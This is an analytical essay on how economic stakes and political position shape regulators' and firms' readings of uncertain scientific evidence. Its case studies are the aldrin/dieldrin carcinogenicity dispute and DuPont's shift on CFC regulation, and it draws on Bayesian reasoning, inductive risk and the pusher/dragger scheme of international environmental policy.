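# How Economic Stakes and Political Position Shape Readings of Uncertain Scientific Evidence

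## How the same findings can support different conclusions

Aldrin and dieldrin are closely related insecticides that farmers used from about 1950, mainly against soil pests. In the 1970s American authorities judged that the two chemicals cause cancer. British authorities did not, although they had access to the same studies. Such disagreements are common in disputes over chemicals, food, medicine and climate, and historians, sociologists and political scientists have often explained them by what each party makes, sells, owns, fears or governs. This explanation is plausible but easy to abuse. When a company denies a hazard, the denial alone does not show whether the company is protecting its sales or has weighed weak evidence in a way that a disinterested scientist could defend.

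A *reading* is the factual conclusion that a party draws from a finding (that dieldrin causes cancer in people, say), as distinct from the policy it favours. A *stake* is what the party gains or loses if governments base policy on a given reading. Stakes depend on *industrial structure*, meaning who produces what in an industry or country, at what cost and profit, and with what substitutes. Shell Chemical was the only American maker of aldrin and dieldrin, and in 1972 about 80 percent of the country's production went onto corn, according to IARC's *Aldrin and Dieldrin* (2019), a review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency. *Political position* is a party's place in government, opposition or international bargaining, together with its policy commitments. Political positions can differ within a single government. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended the two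 pesticides in 1974, Shell, citrus growers and the Secretary of Agriculture challenged the suspension in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which came before Judge Leventhal (1975).

Much of the research on such cases comes from science and technology studies (STS), the academic field that examines how people make, contest and use scientific knowledge and technology. STS researchers use the methods of history, sociology and philosophy to investigate why a community came to hold a scientific claim, whether or not the claim proved right. *Carcinogenic Risk Assessment in the United States and Great Britain* (Gillespie, Eva and Johnston, 1979) applies this approach to the two pesticides.

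### The dispute over mouse tumours

Participants in the American hearings on dieldrin disagreed about what liver tumours in mice meant for people. Nobody denied that dieldrin caused the tumours, which Shell's own laboratories had found.

Shell's witnesses argued that mice develop cancer so readily without any chemical that their tumours predict little. Herbert Perlman, the administrative law judge who heard the evidence, replied that a controlled experiment accounts for this, because both groups of mice get background tumours and the question is whether the treated group gets more. Leventhal added that some of Shell's own positive results came from strains unusually resistant to liver tumours. These answers address whether dieldrin caused the tumours, but not whether a mouse liver is a good guide to a human one. On that question, the officials relied on expert testimony and long experience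 with animal tests.

The disagreement was partly over what "carcinogenic" meant. Perlman counted a chemical as carcinogenic in a species if treated animals got more cancers than the controls, got them sooner, or got certain unusual kinds. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Shell Battles to Save Dieldrin and to Weaken Federal Controls* (1974), an account openly hostile to the company, Shell wanted much more: tumours in two species other than the mouse, spread through the bloodstream to other organs, and growth after transplantation into healthy animals. Environmental Law Reporter's *Aldrin/Dieldrin Suspension Upheld* (1974) reports that Russell Train, the head of the EPA, remarked that those definitions would make it "practically impossible" to find any carcinogen.

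Even what scientists reported seeing could change. In 1971 W. A. D. Anderson, a respected pathologist, examined tissue from animals fed dieldrin and saw nothing unusual. Two years later, a scientist working for the EPA found many cancers on the same slides. Anderson looked again and reported much the same as the EPA scientist, though they still disagreed about which growths were malignant.

Shell relied most on a study of 69 workers at its Dutch plant, all of whom had been exposed for more than ten years and none of whom had cancer. Perlman called that study "of no value", and the arithmetic supports him. Environmental Law Reporter compares the workers with people exposed to the bomb at Hiroshima, 1 in 60 of whom developed leukaemia. Even at that very high rate, a group of 69 would have no cases about 31 percent of the time.

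Britain restricted the pesticides without concluding that they cause cancer, which is a good reason to distinguish how evidence is read from what policy is adopted. The Minister of Agriculture told Parliament that a government advisory committee had rejected the idea that the pesticides presented "a carcinogenic hazard to man" (Hansard, 1964). The same committee recommended ending several uses because residues were building up in the environment. Another committee then advised keeping human intake as low as possible until more was known about possible cancer-causing properties, and a minister answered that legislation on the uses in question would be premature (Hansard, 1967). A further review found no evidence of harm to people, but the government still withdrew more uses (Hansard, 1969).

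British and American regulators may not have been judging the same evidence. Both British reviews came before the American suspension, and the EPA defended its change of course by citing new analyses of old slides and new measurements of residues in food. British officials could have had this material too. But when an MP asked about the last review of these chemicals, the minister cited the 1969 report and said they had been under "continuous review" since (Hansard, 1980).

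Gillespie and colleagues attribute the split to several factors that reinforced one another: the uncertainty of the evidence, the authorities' different standards of carcinogenicity and the social and scientific commitments behind them, which agencies had primary responsibility, how pesticides are regulated, and several cultural and economic considerations. Some of these factors are easy to see in the documents. In Britain, the Minister of Agriculture was in charge and worked through voluntary schemes run jointly with the manufacturers. In 1964 an MP on his own side described him as having been "judge and jury and accused in the same case". American law put the burden of showing safety on the manufacturer, one of several national differences in what counts as proof.

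Makers fought unwelcome findings in both countries, so their economic stake alone does not explain why the two countries reached different conclusions, unless it had more influence in one of them. In 1964, makers told the British minister that they strongly disagreed with his committee's science because their own research suggested that the chemicals stop accumulating once they reach a harmless level.

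### Prior belief

Two people can agree entirely on what an experiment found, and on how well the experimenters did it, and still hold different probabilities afterwards because they held different ones before. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Suppose a finding is four times as likely if a substance is harmful as if it is harmless, which means its likelihood ratio is four. Someone who initially gave the substance a 0.1 probability of being harmful started with odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 0.31. Someone who started at 0.5 moves from even odds to 4 to 1, or 0.80. Both reasoned correctly from the same finding, but the first now thinks the substance is probably safe and the second thinks it is probably harmful.

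A mouse test would have a likelihood ratio of four if every human carcinogen caused tumours in mice and a quarter of harmless substances did too. The dieldrin hearings produced decent evidence on the first condition. Perlman found that every chemical known to cause cancer in people also causes it in animals, with one possible exception, which Karstadt (1975), in *Protecting Public Health From Hazardous Substances*, identifies as arsenic. But this finding does not show how often harmless substances cause tumours in animals. Karstadt also asserts that a chemical that causes cancer in rats or mice will very probably cause it in people. This is the claim a regulator needs, but it does not follow from Perlman's finding.

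Differences in starting point shrink as findings accumulate. After three independent findings, each with a ratio of four, the two people assign probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98. Their views converge this way only if they agree about the ratio.

### The model that links the finding to the risk

By objecting to the mouse evidence, Shell was disputing the ratio. If three-quarters of harmless substances gave mice liver tumours, the ratio would fall from 4 to about 1.3, and the person who began at 0.5 would move only to 0.57. The parties disagree about how a result in one species relates to risk in another, so testing more mice of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement.

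Dose raises a similar problem. Experimenters give animals large doses because small groups cannot reveal small effects, but people eat only traces, so someone has to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. The US National Cancer Institute fed dieldrin to mice for 80 weeks, and *Aldrin/Dieldrin* (1977), a review by a joint expert meeting of the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization (JMPR), reports how many of the males had liver cancer. Two simple curves fit these counts. One is a straight line from the untreated mice to the highest dose, and the other stays flat up to a threshold of 1.3 parts per million (ppm) in the diet and then rises.

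| Dieldrin in diet | Males with liver cancer | Observed | Straight line | Threshold curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 of 92 | 18.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 0.1 ppm | no test | – | 18.8% | 18.5% |
| 2.5 ppm | 12 of 50 | 24.0% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 ppm | 16 of 45 | 35.6% | 35.6% | 35.6% |

These curves are illustrations, and no agency used them. The straight line misses the middle group by 3 percentage points, but the standard error for a group of 50 is about 6 points, so the counts give no good reason to prefer either curve. At 0.1 ppm, the line predicts about 34 extra cancers per 10,000 mice and the threshold curve predicts none. When nearly everyone eats the chemical, most of the argument is about that difference.

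Other evidence can narrow the choice. NIOSH, the American institute for occupational safety and health, reports significant increases in mouse tumours at doses as low as 0.1 and 1 ppm. If those results are sound, the threshold cannot be 1.3 ppm, though one could still argue for a threshold below 0.1 ppm. On the other hand, the studies that JMPR reviewed found no sign that dieldrin damages DNA directly, and toxicologists generally find a threshold more believable for chemicals that do not. Train held that a threshold has no practical significance for carcinogens. Leventhal let this stand, reasoning that the law put the burden of proof on the maker and that a court should not demand "impossible proofs" from the agency.

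The choice of method still affects the official numbers. *Aldrin and Dieldrin*, a later reevaluation of the dose-response data, used newer techniques to estimate cancer slope factors (the added lifetime risk per unit of daily dose) of 3.4 for aldrin and 7.0 for dieldrin. These risks are about 5 times and 2.3 times lower, respectively, than those in the EPA's 1987 assessments.

### The decision threshold

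Parties who agree on the probability of harm can still disagree on what to do. If controlling a substance costs 10 and the harm it may cause would cost 100, acting is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 10/100, or 0.10. This is the *decision threshold*, the probability of harm above which a party thinks action is warranted. The substance's maker might bear the whole cost of control but only 20 of the cost of harm, because the rest falls on people who cannot trace their illness to the product. Its threshold would then be 10/20, or 0.50.

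If the regulator and the maker both assign a probability of 0.3, close to where the sceptic in the earlier example ended up, the expected harm to everyone is 30, three times the cost of control. The maker's share of that harm is 6, which is less than the cost of control. The regulator therefore acts and the maker resists, even though they agree on the facts. A liability rule that charged the maker for all of the harm would lower its threshold to 0.10 without any new experiments. This simplified calculation assumes that control removes all of the harm and that everyone cares only about expected cost.

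The dieldrin hearings give an unusually clear example. Don Stevenson, director of Shell's research laboratories at Tunstall in England, testified that even a chemical that caused cancer in rats had only about a 70 percent chance of causing it in people. (Karstadt gives the same figure for mice, so the exact claim is a little uncertain.) Perlman asked whether 70 percent was not enough for a ban. Stevenson thought not, "because on this basis you rule out many potentially useful compounds", in Environmental Law Reporter's account, and he did not say what figure would be enough. His reason was the loss of useful chemicals, not whether rats resemble people. On the formula above, a threshold over 0.7 means that the loss from banning a chemical is more than 70 percent of the harm a real carcinogen would do if it stayed on the market. That is a strong claim, and others could have challenged it if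 he had stated it openly. Perlman found that losing aldrin and dieldrin would have a negligible effect on American crops.

This doesn't show that Stevenson was reasoning from the company's stake, since farmers and consumers also lose when a useful compound disappears. The exchange does show how a stake can openly shape a party's *policy*, through what the party stands to lose. Whether the stake also shapes the party's *reading* of the evidence, by making a low prior or a convenient model feel natural, is a separate question. Accounts that explain a party's beliefs or claims by its stake are called *interest explanations*, and STS scholars have argued for decades over when they hold.

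Outsiders easily confuse disagreement about the evidence with disagreement about how much risk justifies action, because legal tests tend to be framed as questions of fact. American officials had to decide whether dieldrin was an "imminent hazard", and a company that thinks a 0.3 probability of harm is too low for a ban will find it more effective to argue that the hazard is unproven than to explain how little of the harm it would bear. Gillespie and colleagues observe that regulators, too, tend to justify their decisions by appealing to science. They take the dieldrin case as evidence that a clean division between facts and values is inadequate for analysing such decisions.

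### Inductive risk

Anyone deciding whether the evidence is good enough to say "dieldrin is a carcinogen" can make two mistakes, accepting the hypothesis when it is false or rejecting it when it is true. Philosophers call the risk of either error *inductive risk*. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must have judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more assurance that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science, before politicians use the results.

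Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that accepting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. A scientist should report a probability and let others act on it. One of his reasons was that the same hypothesis serves many purposes. The evidence that a batch of vaccine is free of live virus may be enough for a veterinarian but not for a physician, and both can use a probability. The exchange between Stevenson and Perlman comes close to Jeffrey's ideal, in that the expert gives a probability of 70 percent and the official asks whether that is enough.

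Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can simply report probabilities. To report that the probability is 0.7, he argued, is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.7 rather than 0.5 or 0.9. That also requires enough evidence, and how much is enough again depends on how serious a mistake would be, so the value judgement remains, one step earlier. The argument is clever but probably not decisive, because a person can have a degree of confidence in something without first accepting a proposition about that degree, just as a person can be in pain without concluding that they are. And even if reporting a probability does involve some acceptance, an expert who gives a range hides less from the official than one who gives a verdict.

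In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) made a stronger argument by examining the choices scientists make before anyone computes a probability. They choose a significance level, decide whether a smudge on a slide is a tumour, and pick a dose-response model. Each choice trades one kind of error against the other, and no one attaches a probability to every slide. Her main case was dioxin, where pathologists counted different numbers of cancers in the same rat livers. Anderson's slides fit her account well. If a borderline growth could be called benign or malignant, the pathologist's call determines the count, which determines the probability, and an official who receives only the probability can't undo that call.

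In *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher Daniel Hicks applies the idea to climate science. In the 2000s Steven McIntyre, who had spent his career in mining, and the economist Ross McKitrick attacked the statistics behind the "hockey stick", a graph that shows recent warming as abrupt compared with the past thousand years. Two climate scientists, Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann, replied that the critics worked hard to avoid accepting a bad temperature reconstruction but ignored the risk of rejecting a good one. McIntyre more or less agreed, writing that his concern was with false positives. A false positive here costs money in needless climate policy, and a false negative leaves warming unchecked, so how much evidence to demand depends partly on which error one fears more.

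The argument so far rests on what the parties wrote. Hicks goes further and suggests that McIntyre's years in mining and McKitrick's links to think-tanks worried about the cost of climate policy explain why they feared false positives. His evidence is their careers and affiliations, which are compatible with other explanations. A statistician with no financial stake in coal might also think that false positives are the main danger in a young field.

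In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas limits what inductive risk can justify. The consequences of error may affect how much evidence a person demands, but they may not stand in for evidence. If false alarms had serious consequences, Shell could justifiably ask for more proof that dieldrin harms people, perhaps even for tumours in a second species, but that would not make 69 healthy workers strong evidence of safety.

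### Whether more research settles the dispute

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) that collecting more evidence will not resolve the uncertainty around some questions. He called a question *trans-scientific* if it can be stated in the language of science but science cannot answer it. His best-known example was low-dose radiation. A direct experiment to establish at 95 percent confidence whether 150 millirems raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent would require about eight billion mice.

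The low-dose question about dieldrin is less extreme, but experiments still cannot answer it in practice. An experimenter would need roughly 200,000 mice in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the 5 percent significance level, the 0.34-point increase that the straight line predicts at 0.1 ppm. The National Cancer Institute used 50. In studies of people, as Leventhal noted, researchers could not assemble an uncontaminated group for comparison, because more than 96 percent of the human fat samples that the EPA tested between 1970 and 1972 contained dieldrin. The cancers might also take decades to appear. Perlman thought it "irresponsible in the extreme" to wait for proof in people, and Karstadt wrote that waiting amounts to using the public as guinea pigs. Both remarks are judgements about which error is worse when experiments cannot settle the question.

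*How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (Sarewitz 2004) argues that more research can harden a dispute, because nature is complicated enough to supply each side with respectable facts and each scientific discipline has its own view of what matters. New studies then give the parties more facts to choose from. The dispute over genetically modified crops partly fits this pattern. Hicks reports that some ecologists, who study complex systems and unintended consequences, are more sceptical than other biologists, and that experts in favour of the crops tend to cite surveys of farmers while experts against them cite controlled experiments. The surveys describe real farms but use weaker methods, while the experiments use stronger methods but are less like real farms. Another study of either type will therefore please those who already preferred that type.

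Bayes' rule limits Sarewitz's claim that more research can harden disagreement. When parties agree on what a result would mean, further results must bring their views closer together. Their disagreement can harden only if they disagree about what the results mean, choose which studies to count, or are arguing about something no study addresses.

Mason‐Renton, Vazquez and colleagues (2019), in *Science for Policy*, examined an environmental debate in which both sides based their case on scientific evidence. They compared the two sides' framing of the problem, wording, interpretation of the evidence and policy recommendations. One side stressed that no evidence shows harm from present practice, said little about uncertainty, believed nature could cope and distrusted technological solutions. The other side stressed what is still unknown about environmental effects and trusted technology. Mason‐Renton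 and colleagues link the different interpretations to views of nature as either robust or vulnerable, and they suspect that the disagreement over technology may really be about governance and the economy.

This supports one part of Sarewitz's argument, that people with different outlooks interpret the same body of research differently. But it is a poor test of whether more research hardens positions, because the study compares two sets of arguments and does not follow anyone's views before and after new results. The study treats it as already well documented that more research can have this effect. A comparison of texts also cannot show whether a view of nature produced the interpretation or whether a party chose the view of nature that suited its case.

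In 1974 Perlman was "hesitantly unwilling" to call dieldrin a carcinogen in rats, while Train, on the same data, saw a "strong probability". Leventhal attributed the difference to policy, and the two statements are compatible, since Perlman declined to accept a hypothesis as conclusive and Train reported how likely it was. Later tests at the National Cancer Institute did not settle the question. According to the National Toxicology Program's summary, none of the tumours in the first rat strain could clearly be tied to aldrin or dieldrin. For one kind of tumour, the excess was significant against a pooled group of untreated rats but disappeared against the small group of controls matched to the experiment. A second strain showed no effect of dieldrin either. Yet tallies of the wider literature disagree. The Carcinogenic Potency Database, a large collection of animal cancer tests, lists no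 positive result for dieldrin in rats, whereas NIOSH counts significantly more tumours in 6 of 8 rat experiments with the two pesticides, at sites that varied between experiments. Readers will discount most of those six if they expect a real carcinogen to affect the same organ each time, but not if they count any excess of tumours.

Research on mice gave both sides new arguments but did not settle the dispute. JMPR describes work showing that mice turn about 23 percent of a dose of dieldrin into one breakdown product, compared with 1 or 2 percent in rats, rabbits, monkeys and chimpanzees. This difference could mean that the liver tumours are specific to mice. The EPA nonetheless classed aldrin and dieldrin as probable human carcinogens in 1987, largely because of those tumours. *Reassessment of human cancer risk of aldrin/dieldrin* (Stevenson, Walborg and colleagues, 1999) reopened the question.

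## How industrial structure sets the stake: CFC producers and coal-burning states

The makers of aldrin and dieldrin fought unwelcome findings in both Britain and America, which makes it hard to tell what difference their stake made. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) allow a better comparison because the largest producer broke with the others in 1986. CFCs are stable, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and the cleaning of electronics. From 1974 scientists suspected that CFCs were destroying ozone in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, while much of the science was uncertain.

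### DuPont's resistance, 1974 to 1985

In the mid-1970s DuPont, the American company that sold CFCs as Freon, had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. These figures come from *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997), a history of DuPont's strategy written with the help of company officials. CFCs were cheap relative to the cost of shipping them, so producers made them near their customers.

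In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine is a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years while scientists resolved the uncertainties. It and other chemical companies put $3–5 million into academic research, and DuPont promised to stop production if "credible research" showed a "significant threat" to health or the environment. Like Shell's witness at the dieldrin hearings, the company did not say how much evidence would be enough. It also warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

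In 1975, before regulators acted, Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other consumer-goods companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then phased out nonessential aerosol uses. European governments rejected this approach, so Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and France's Atochem went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the American ban. The American producers now had more manufacturing capacity than they needed, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for over a decade.

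In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted an ozone loss of 16 percent, the EPA proposed to control other uses of CFCs and eventually to ban them altogether. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to resist. The Academy's reports of 1982 and 1983 then put the expected loss at only 2–4 percent, which weakened the case for new controls, and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for them. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* puts the company's spending on that research in the late 1970s at some $70 million.

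A scientist who had no stake and followed the published estimates would also have worried less in 1983 than in 1980. It is therefore hard to tell from DuPont's resistance in those years whether its stake affected how it read the evidence.

### The change of position in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen about 40 percent below its level in the 1960s. The models had not predicted anything like it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, later told a Senate committee that most scientists at the time still regarded the "ozone hole" as an anomaly that might have natural causes, and that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). But the public found a hole much more alarming than a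 forecast of slow decline.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began to review the evidence in light of rising CFC production. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the loss of the American spray-can market. Steed and McFarland used models and assumptions similar to those in a recent World Meteorological Organization report and found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. In September, after the Alliance announced its own change of position, the company publicly backed international limits.

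DuPont explained the decision in a published position statement. Its policy had changed much more than its interpretation of the science. The company still saw no immediate hazard from current emissions and still described the uncertainties as large. In the late 1970s, it had argued for waiting because it expected answers fairly soon and world production was not growing. By 1986, production was back at its old peak, and DuPont thought the main questions might take decades to resolve. All the models now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to three to five times their current level. Emissions triple in 37 years at 3 percent annual growth and in 23 years at 5 percent, so a few decades of waiting could bring them into that range. DuPont concluded that it would be "prudent" to limit emissions in the meantime.

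This is a good argument, and a company with nothing at stake could have made it. The European producers had access to the same models but did not make the argument.

DuPont said that by 1980 it had identified several compounds that met its environmental safety criteria and could replace CFCs in some uses. It said that with the right incentives, they could be on the market in volume in about five years. That admission greatly strengthened the case for getting rid of CFCs. DuPont blamed the delay on customers and regulators, who had given it no reason to build the plants.

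### What DuPont stood to gain

DuPont had earned little from ordinary CFCs since the late 1970s. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were likely to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the two most common CFCs. Profit would rise by less than these prices suggest, because the substitutes cost more to make and each required an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. But the size of that investment would also keep smaller competitors out. Refrigerator makers could afford the higher price because refrigerant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost, though they had no reason to pay it while CFCs were still on sale. Richard Heckert, who became DuPont's chairman, wrote that without regulation the substitutes "could never hope to compete".

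DuPont's stake in regulation therefore depended on who would have to obey it. Without any new rule, the company would keep a growing business that made little money. A rule for the United States alone risked repeating the 1970s, when American producers lost part of the world market because of a domestic ban while European firms kept selling. A rule for every country would create a market for expensive new chemicals that DuPont could expect to lead because of its research capacity. By 1986 Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless industry acted, which made an international treaty even more attractive. DuPont's support for the treaty depended partly on assurances from American officials that it would give European producers no competitive advantage.

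The European firms had kept their aerosol market, and their governments weren't threatening them with strict rules. The firms feared that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough in substitutes. When they did accept limits on world production in early 1987, they wanted the limits high enough to allow some growth.

Benedick describes very close ties between these firms and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union. He writes that the EC's position rested largely on the "self-serving data and contentions" of a few companies, including ICI, Atochem and Germany's Hoechst. He also reports that company executives often sat on official delegations, and that the Americans once found an official EC instruction on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick negotiated against the EC, which is a reason for caution about his view of its motives. His claim about the letterhead is more specific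 and harder to dismiss, but it indicates only who drafted the instruction, not whether the drafter believed that CFCs were safe.

In one sentence, Benedick also accuses some governments both of letting commercial self-interest influence their interpretation of the science and of using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. These accusations differ, because a government that needs an excuse may privately read the evidence just as its critics do. Most of what Benedick reports supports the second accusation better than the first. For instance, he says that in 1985 Britain, for "obvious political motives", stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the ozone hole, and that the American chemical manufacturers' association paid instead. If he is right about the motive, British officials were worried about what further measurements would show, which suggests that they were not confident that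 CFCs were harmless.

### Profit or persuasion

Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's decision mainly to the prospect of higher profits from substitutes and the threat of domestic regulation. The political scientist Peter Haas gives scientists a larger role. He uses the term *epistemic community* for a transnational network of experts who agree on what causes a problem and which policies would control it. Such experts gain influence when governments face a technical question that they cannot answer themselves. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) draws on more than 35 interviews and on files from the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme. Haas argues that atmospheric scientists and allied policymakers gathered information on ozone, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both to formulate policy. He considers their influence on the United States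 and DuPont their most important achievement because it changed the situation for every other government and firm.

The two explanations are harder to separate than they seem. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the people Haas had in mind, includes Molina, Rowland and several other atmospheric scientists, as well as Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If officials who wanted controls belonged to the community, pressure from the American government is evidence for Haas's explanation as well as Maxwell and Briscoe's.

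Timing helps a little to explain why DuPont changed its position. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, and DuPont knew of possible substitutes by 1980, but it spent the next few years resisting regulation and cut its research on alternatives. The hope of profit was not enough to change its position then. Between 1985 and 1986, the ozone hole appeared, CFC production passed its old peak, and American regulators began to discuss an 85 percent cut. Scientific evidence alone, however, cannot explain why DuPont moved before ICI or Atochem.

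Falkner addresses this question most directly, though he is judging DuPont's second move, in March 1988. That month a NASA-led panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, with losses of up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within about a week DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. Its managers cited the science as their reason, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

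Falkner accepts that the growing evidence mattered, but he points out that the report neither proved the CFC theory conclusively nor required any particular policy. DuPont could have defended the 50 percent cut agreed at Montreal as a reasonable precaution. Most industries that used CFCs continued to defend it that way, with the same report available to them. DuPont saw where the science was heading and hoped to get an orderly phaseout by moving first.

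Other accounts treat the evidence of 1988 as stronger. Benedick says it implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", and Maxwell and Briscoe say aircraft measurements had definitively linked chlorine to the Antarctic hole, although the losses further north remained unexplained. Falkner may therefore understate the scientific case. His comparison with the user industries still holds, because they had access to the same report.

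His reasoning, applied to 1986, suggests that new evidence and politics explain when DuPont moved, while its commercial position explains why it moved before other producers. Maxwell and Briscoe reach a similar conclusion about the treaty as a whole, which they think needed scientific knowledge, political values and economic incentives to align.

### What a comparison of firms can isolate

DuPont and its European rivals made the same chemicals and could read the same published research, which is fairly good evidence that the science alone did not determine what a producer would support in 1986. Economic stakes may not fully explain why their positions differed, because DuPont also employed its own atmospheric scientist, had carried out its own assessment, and dealt with a different government.

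Following a single firm over time does not show whether evidence or stakes changed its position, because the two changed together. Hoechst accepted an eventual phaseout in December 1988 and adopted a target of 1995 the following April. Any of several factors could explain the decision. By then the case against CFCs was stronger, and the treaty was creating a market for substitutes. A German parliamentary commission had called for a 95 percent reduction, and Greenpeace was campaigning against the company. Hoechst was also moving from bulk chemicals into more profitable specialties, and CFCs brought in only 0.5 percent of its turnover.

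A later dispute, over two families of chemicals that could replace CFCs, comes closer to separating the effect of evidence from that of economic stakes. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do, while hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. DuPont and Atochem expanded HCFC production while also developing HFCs, but ICI moved more decisively to HFCs. Falkner reports that by the early 1990s the Europeans, except France, were campaigning for an early end to certain transitional substitutes. This nearly reversed the roles of the mid-1980s, when the Americans had wanted the stricter treaty. Both sides knew that HCFCs did some damage to ozone, and their positions on how soon to give them up largely followed the products their leading companies had chosen. The French exception fits this pattern, since Atochem was French. Italy fits less well, because Italy's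 Montedison had made the same choice as DuPont, yet Falkner does not list Italy as an exception. Political culture, the rival explanation, also has trouble accounting for such a quick change because it relies on lasting national habits.

Firms' judgements about whether they could do without CFCs also followed their commercial ties. Electronics companies at first called the solvent CFC-113 essential. But solvents were a tiny part of their products' value, and the companies did not depend on chemical companies for their success and were used to changing their processes quickly. In 1988 AT&T and a partner announced a replacement derived from a natural product. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes that year to 126,500 in 1992.

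Refrigerator and air-conditioner manufacturers, who worked closely with the chemical companies, also called CFCs essential and waited for their suppliers to find a replacement. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Hydrocarbons could already replace CFCs in household refrigerators, but manufacturers had rejected them. After Greenpeace helped a nearly bankrupt East German firm release a hydrocarbon model, the main German manufacturers first campaigned against the technology and then adopted it. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the German household market.

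Maxwell and Briscoe observe that after DuPont committed to a phaseout, it also stopped stressing the uncertainties in the science and began to stress the risks of delay. In 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the timetable. One would expect such a change if DuPont's economic stake influenced how it presented the evidence, but the evidence was also much stronger by 1991.

### Pushers and draggers

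A government's stake includes damage to its own people and land as well as costs to its industries. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, reduced this stake to two quantities. *Ecological vulnerability* is how much a country suffers from the pollution, and *abatement cost* is what it would have to spend to reduce it. Rating each as high or low gives four groups of countries:

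| | Low ecological vulnerability | High ecological vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystanders | Pushers |
| **High abatement cost** | Draggers | Intermediates |

Pushers can be expected to demand strict international rules and draggers to resist them, with the other two groups in between. Countries can change groups, for instance when a new technology makes abatement cheaper.

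*The Impact of International and Domestic Factors* (Sprinz, 1992) describes an earlier scheme by the political scientist Volker von Prittwitz, which divides a country's interests into those of polluters, victims and third parties who sell equipment or substitutes. The table leaves out third parties, who profit only if the problem persists and governments decide to fight it. Under this scheme, DuPont began to change from a polluter into a third party in 1986.

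Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the table on the ozone negotiations and on European talks about acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from burning fuel turn into acids in the air. They expressed abatement costs as a share of national income to reflect each country's relative effort. For acid rain, they took the costs from a model of sulphur reductions in each European country. They used thresholds or averages to divide the countries into high and low groups.

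Vulnerability was harder to measure. For ozone, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta used skin cancer rates, which depend on complexion and sunbathing as well as on ultraviolet radiation. Complexion is relevant to vulnerability, though, because a fair-skinned population has more to lose from a thinner ozone layer. For acid rain, they used maps of *critical loads*, the amounts of acid that soils and waters can absorb without damage. The maps dated from 1991, six years after the treaty they were used to explain. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta defend this choice by arguing that earlier efforts had not greatly improved the ecosystems, and that dividing countries into high and low vulnerability hides small errors. The second point is probably right, except for countries near the dividing line.

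In *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) review the scheme's predictions, which were largely correct for ozone. For acid rain, the scheme explained the pushers well, but countries in all three other groups mostly did little about sulphur. The review also describes Ian Rowlands's test of the scheme on climate policy, in which 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. This is weak support, because Rowlands sorted responses into three kinds, and random guessing would get 8 right on average and 11 or more about one time in seven.

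Sprinz's own statistical study of acid rain found that a country's support for strict rules was more closely associated with the cost of regulation and access to technology than with its exchange of pollution with its neighbours. Some critics have suggested dropping vulnerability from the scheme. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reasonably object that a country with nothing to lose from pollution would have no reason to accept a costly remedy.

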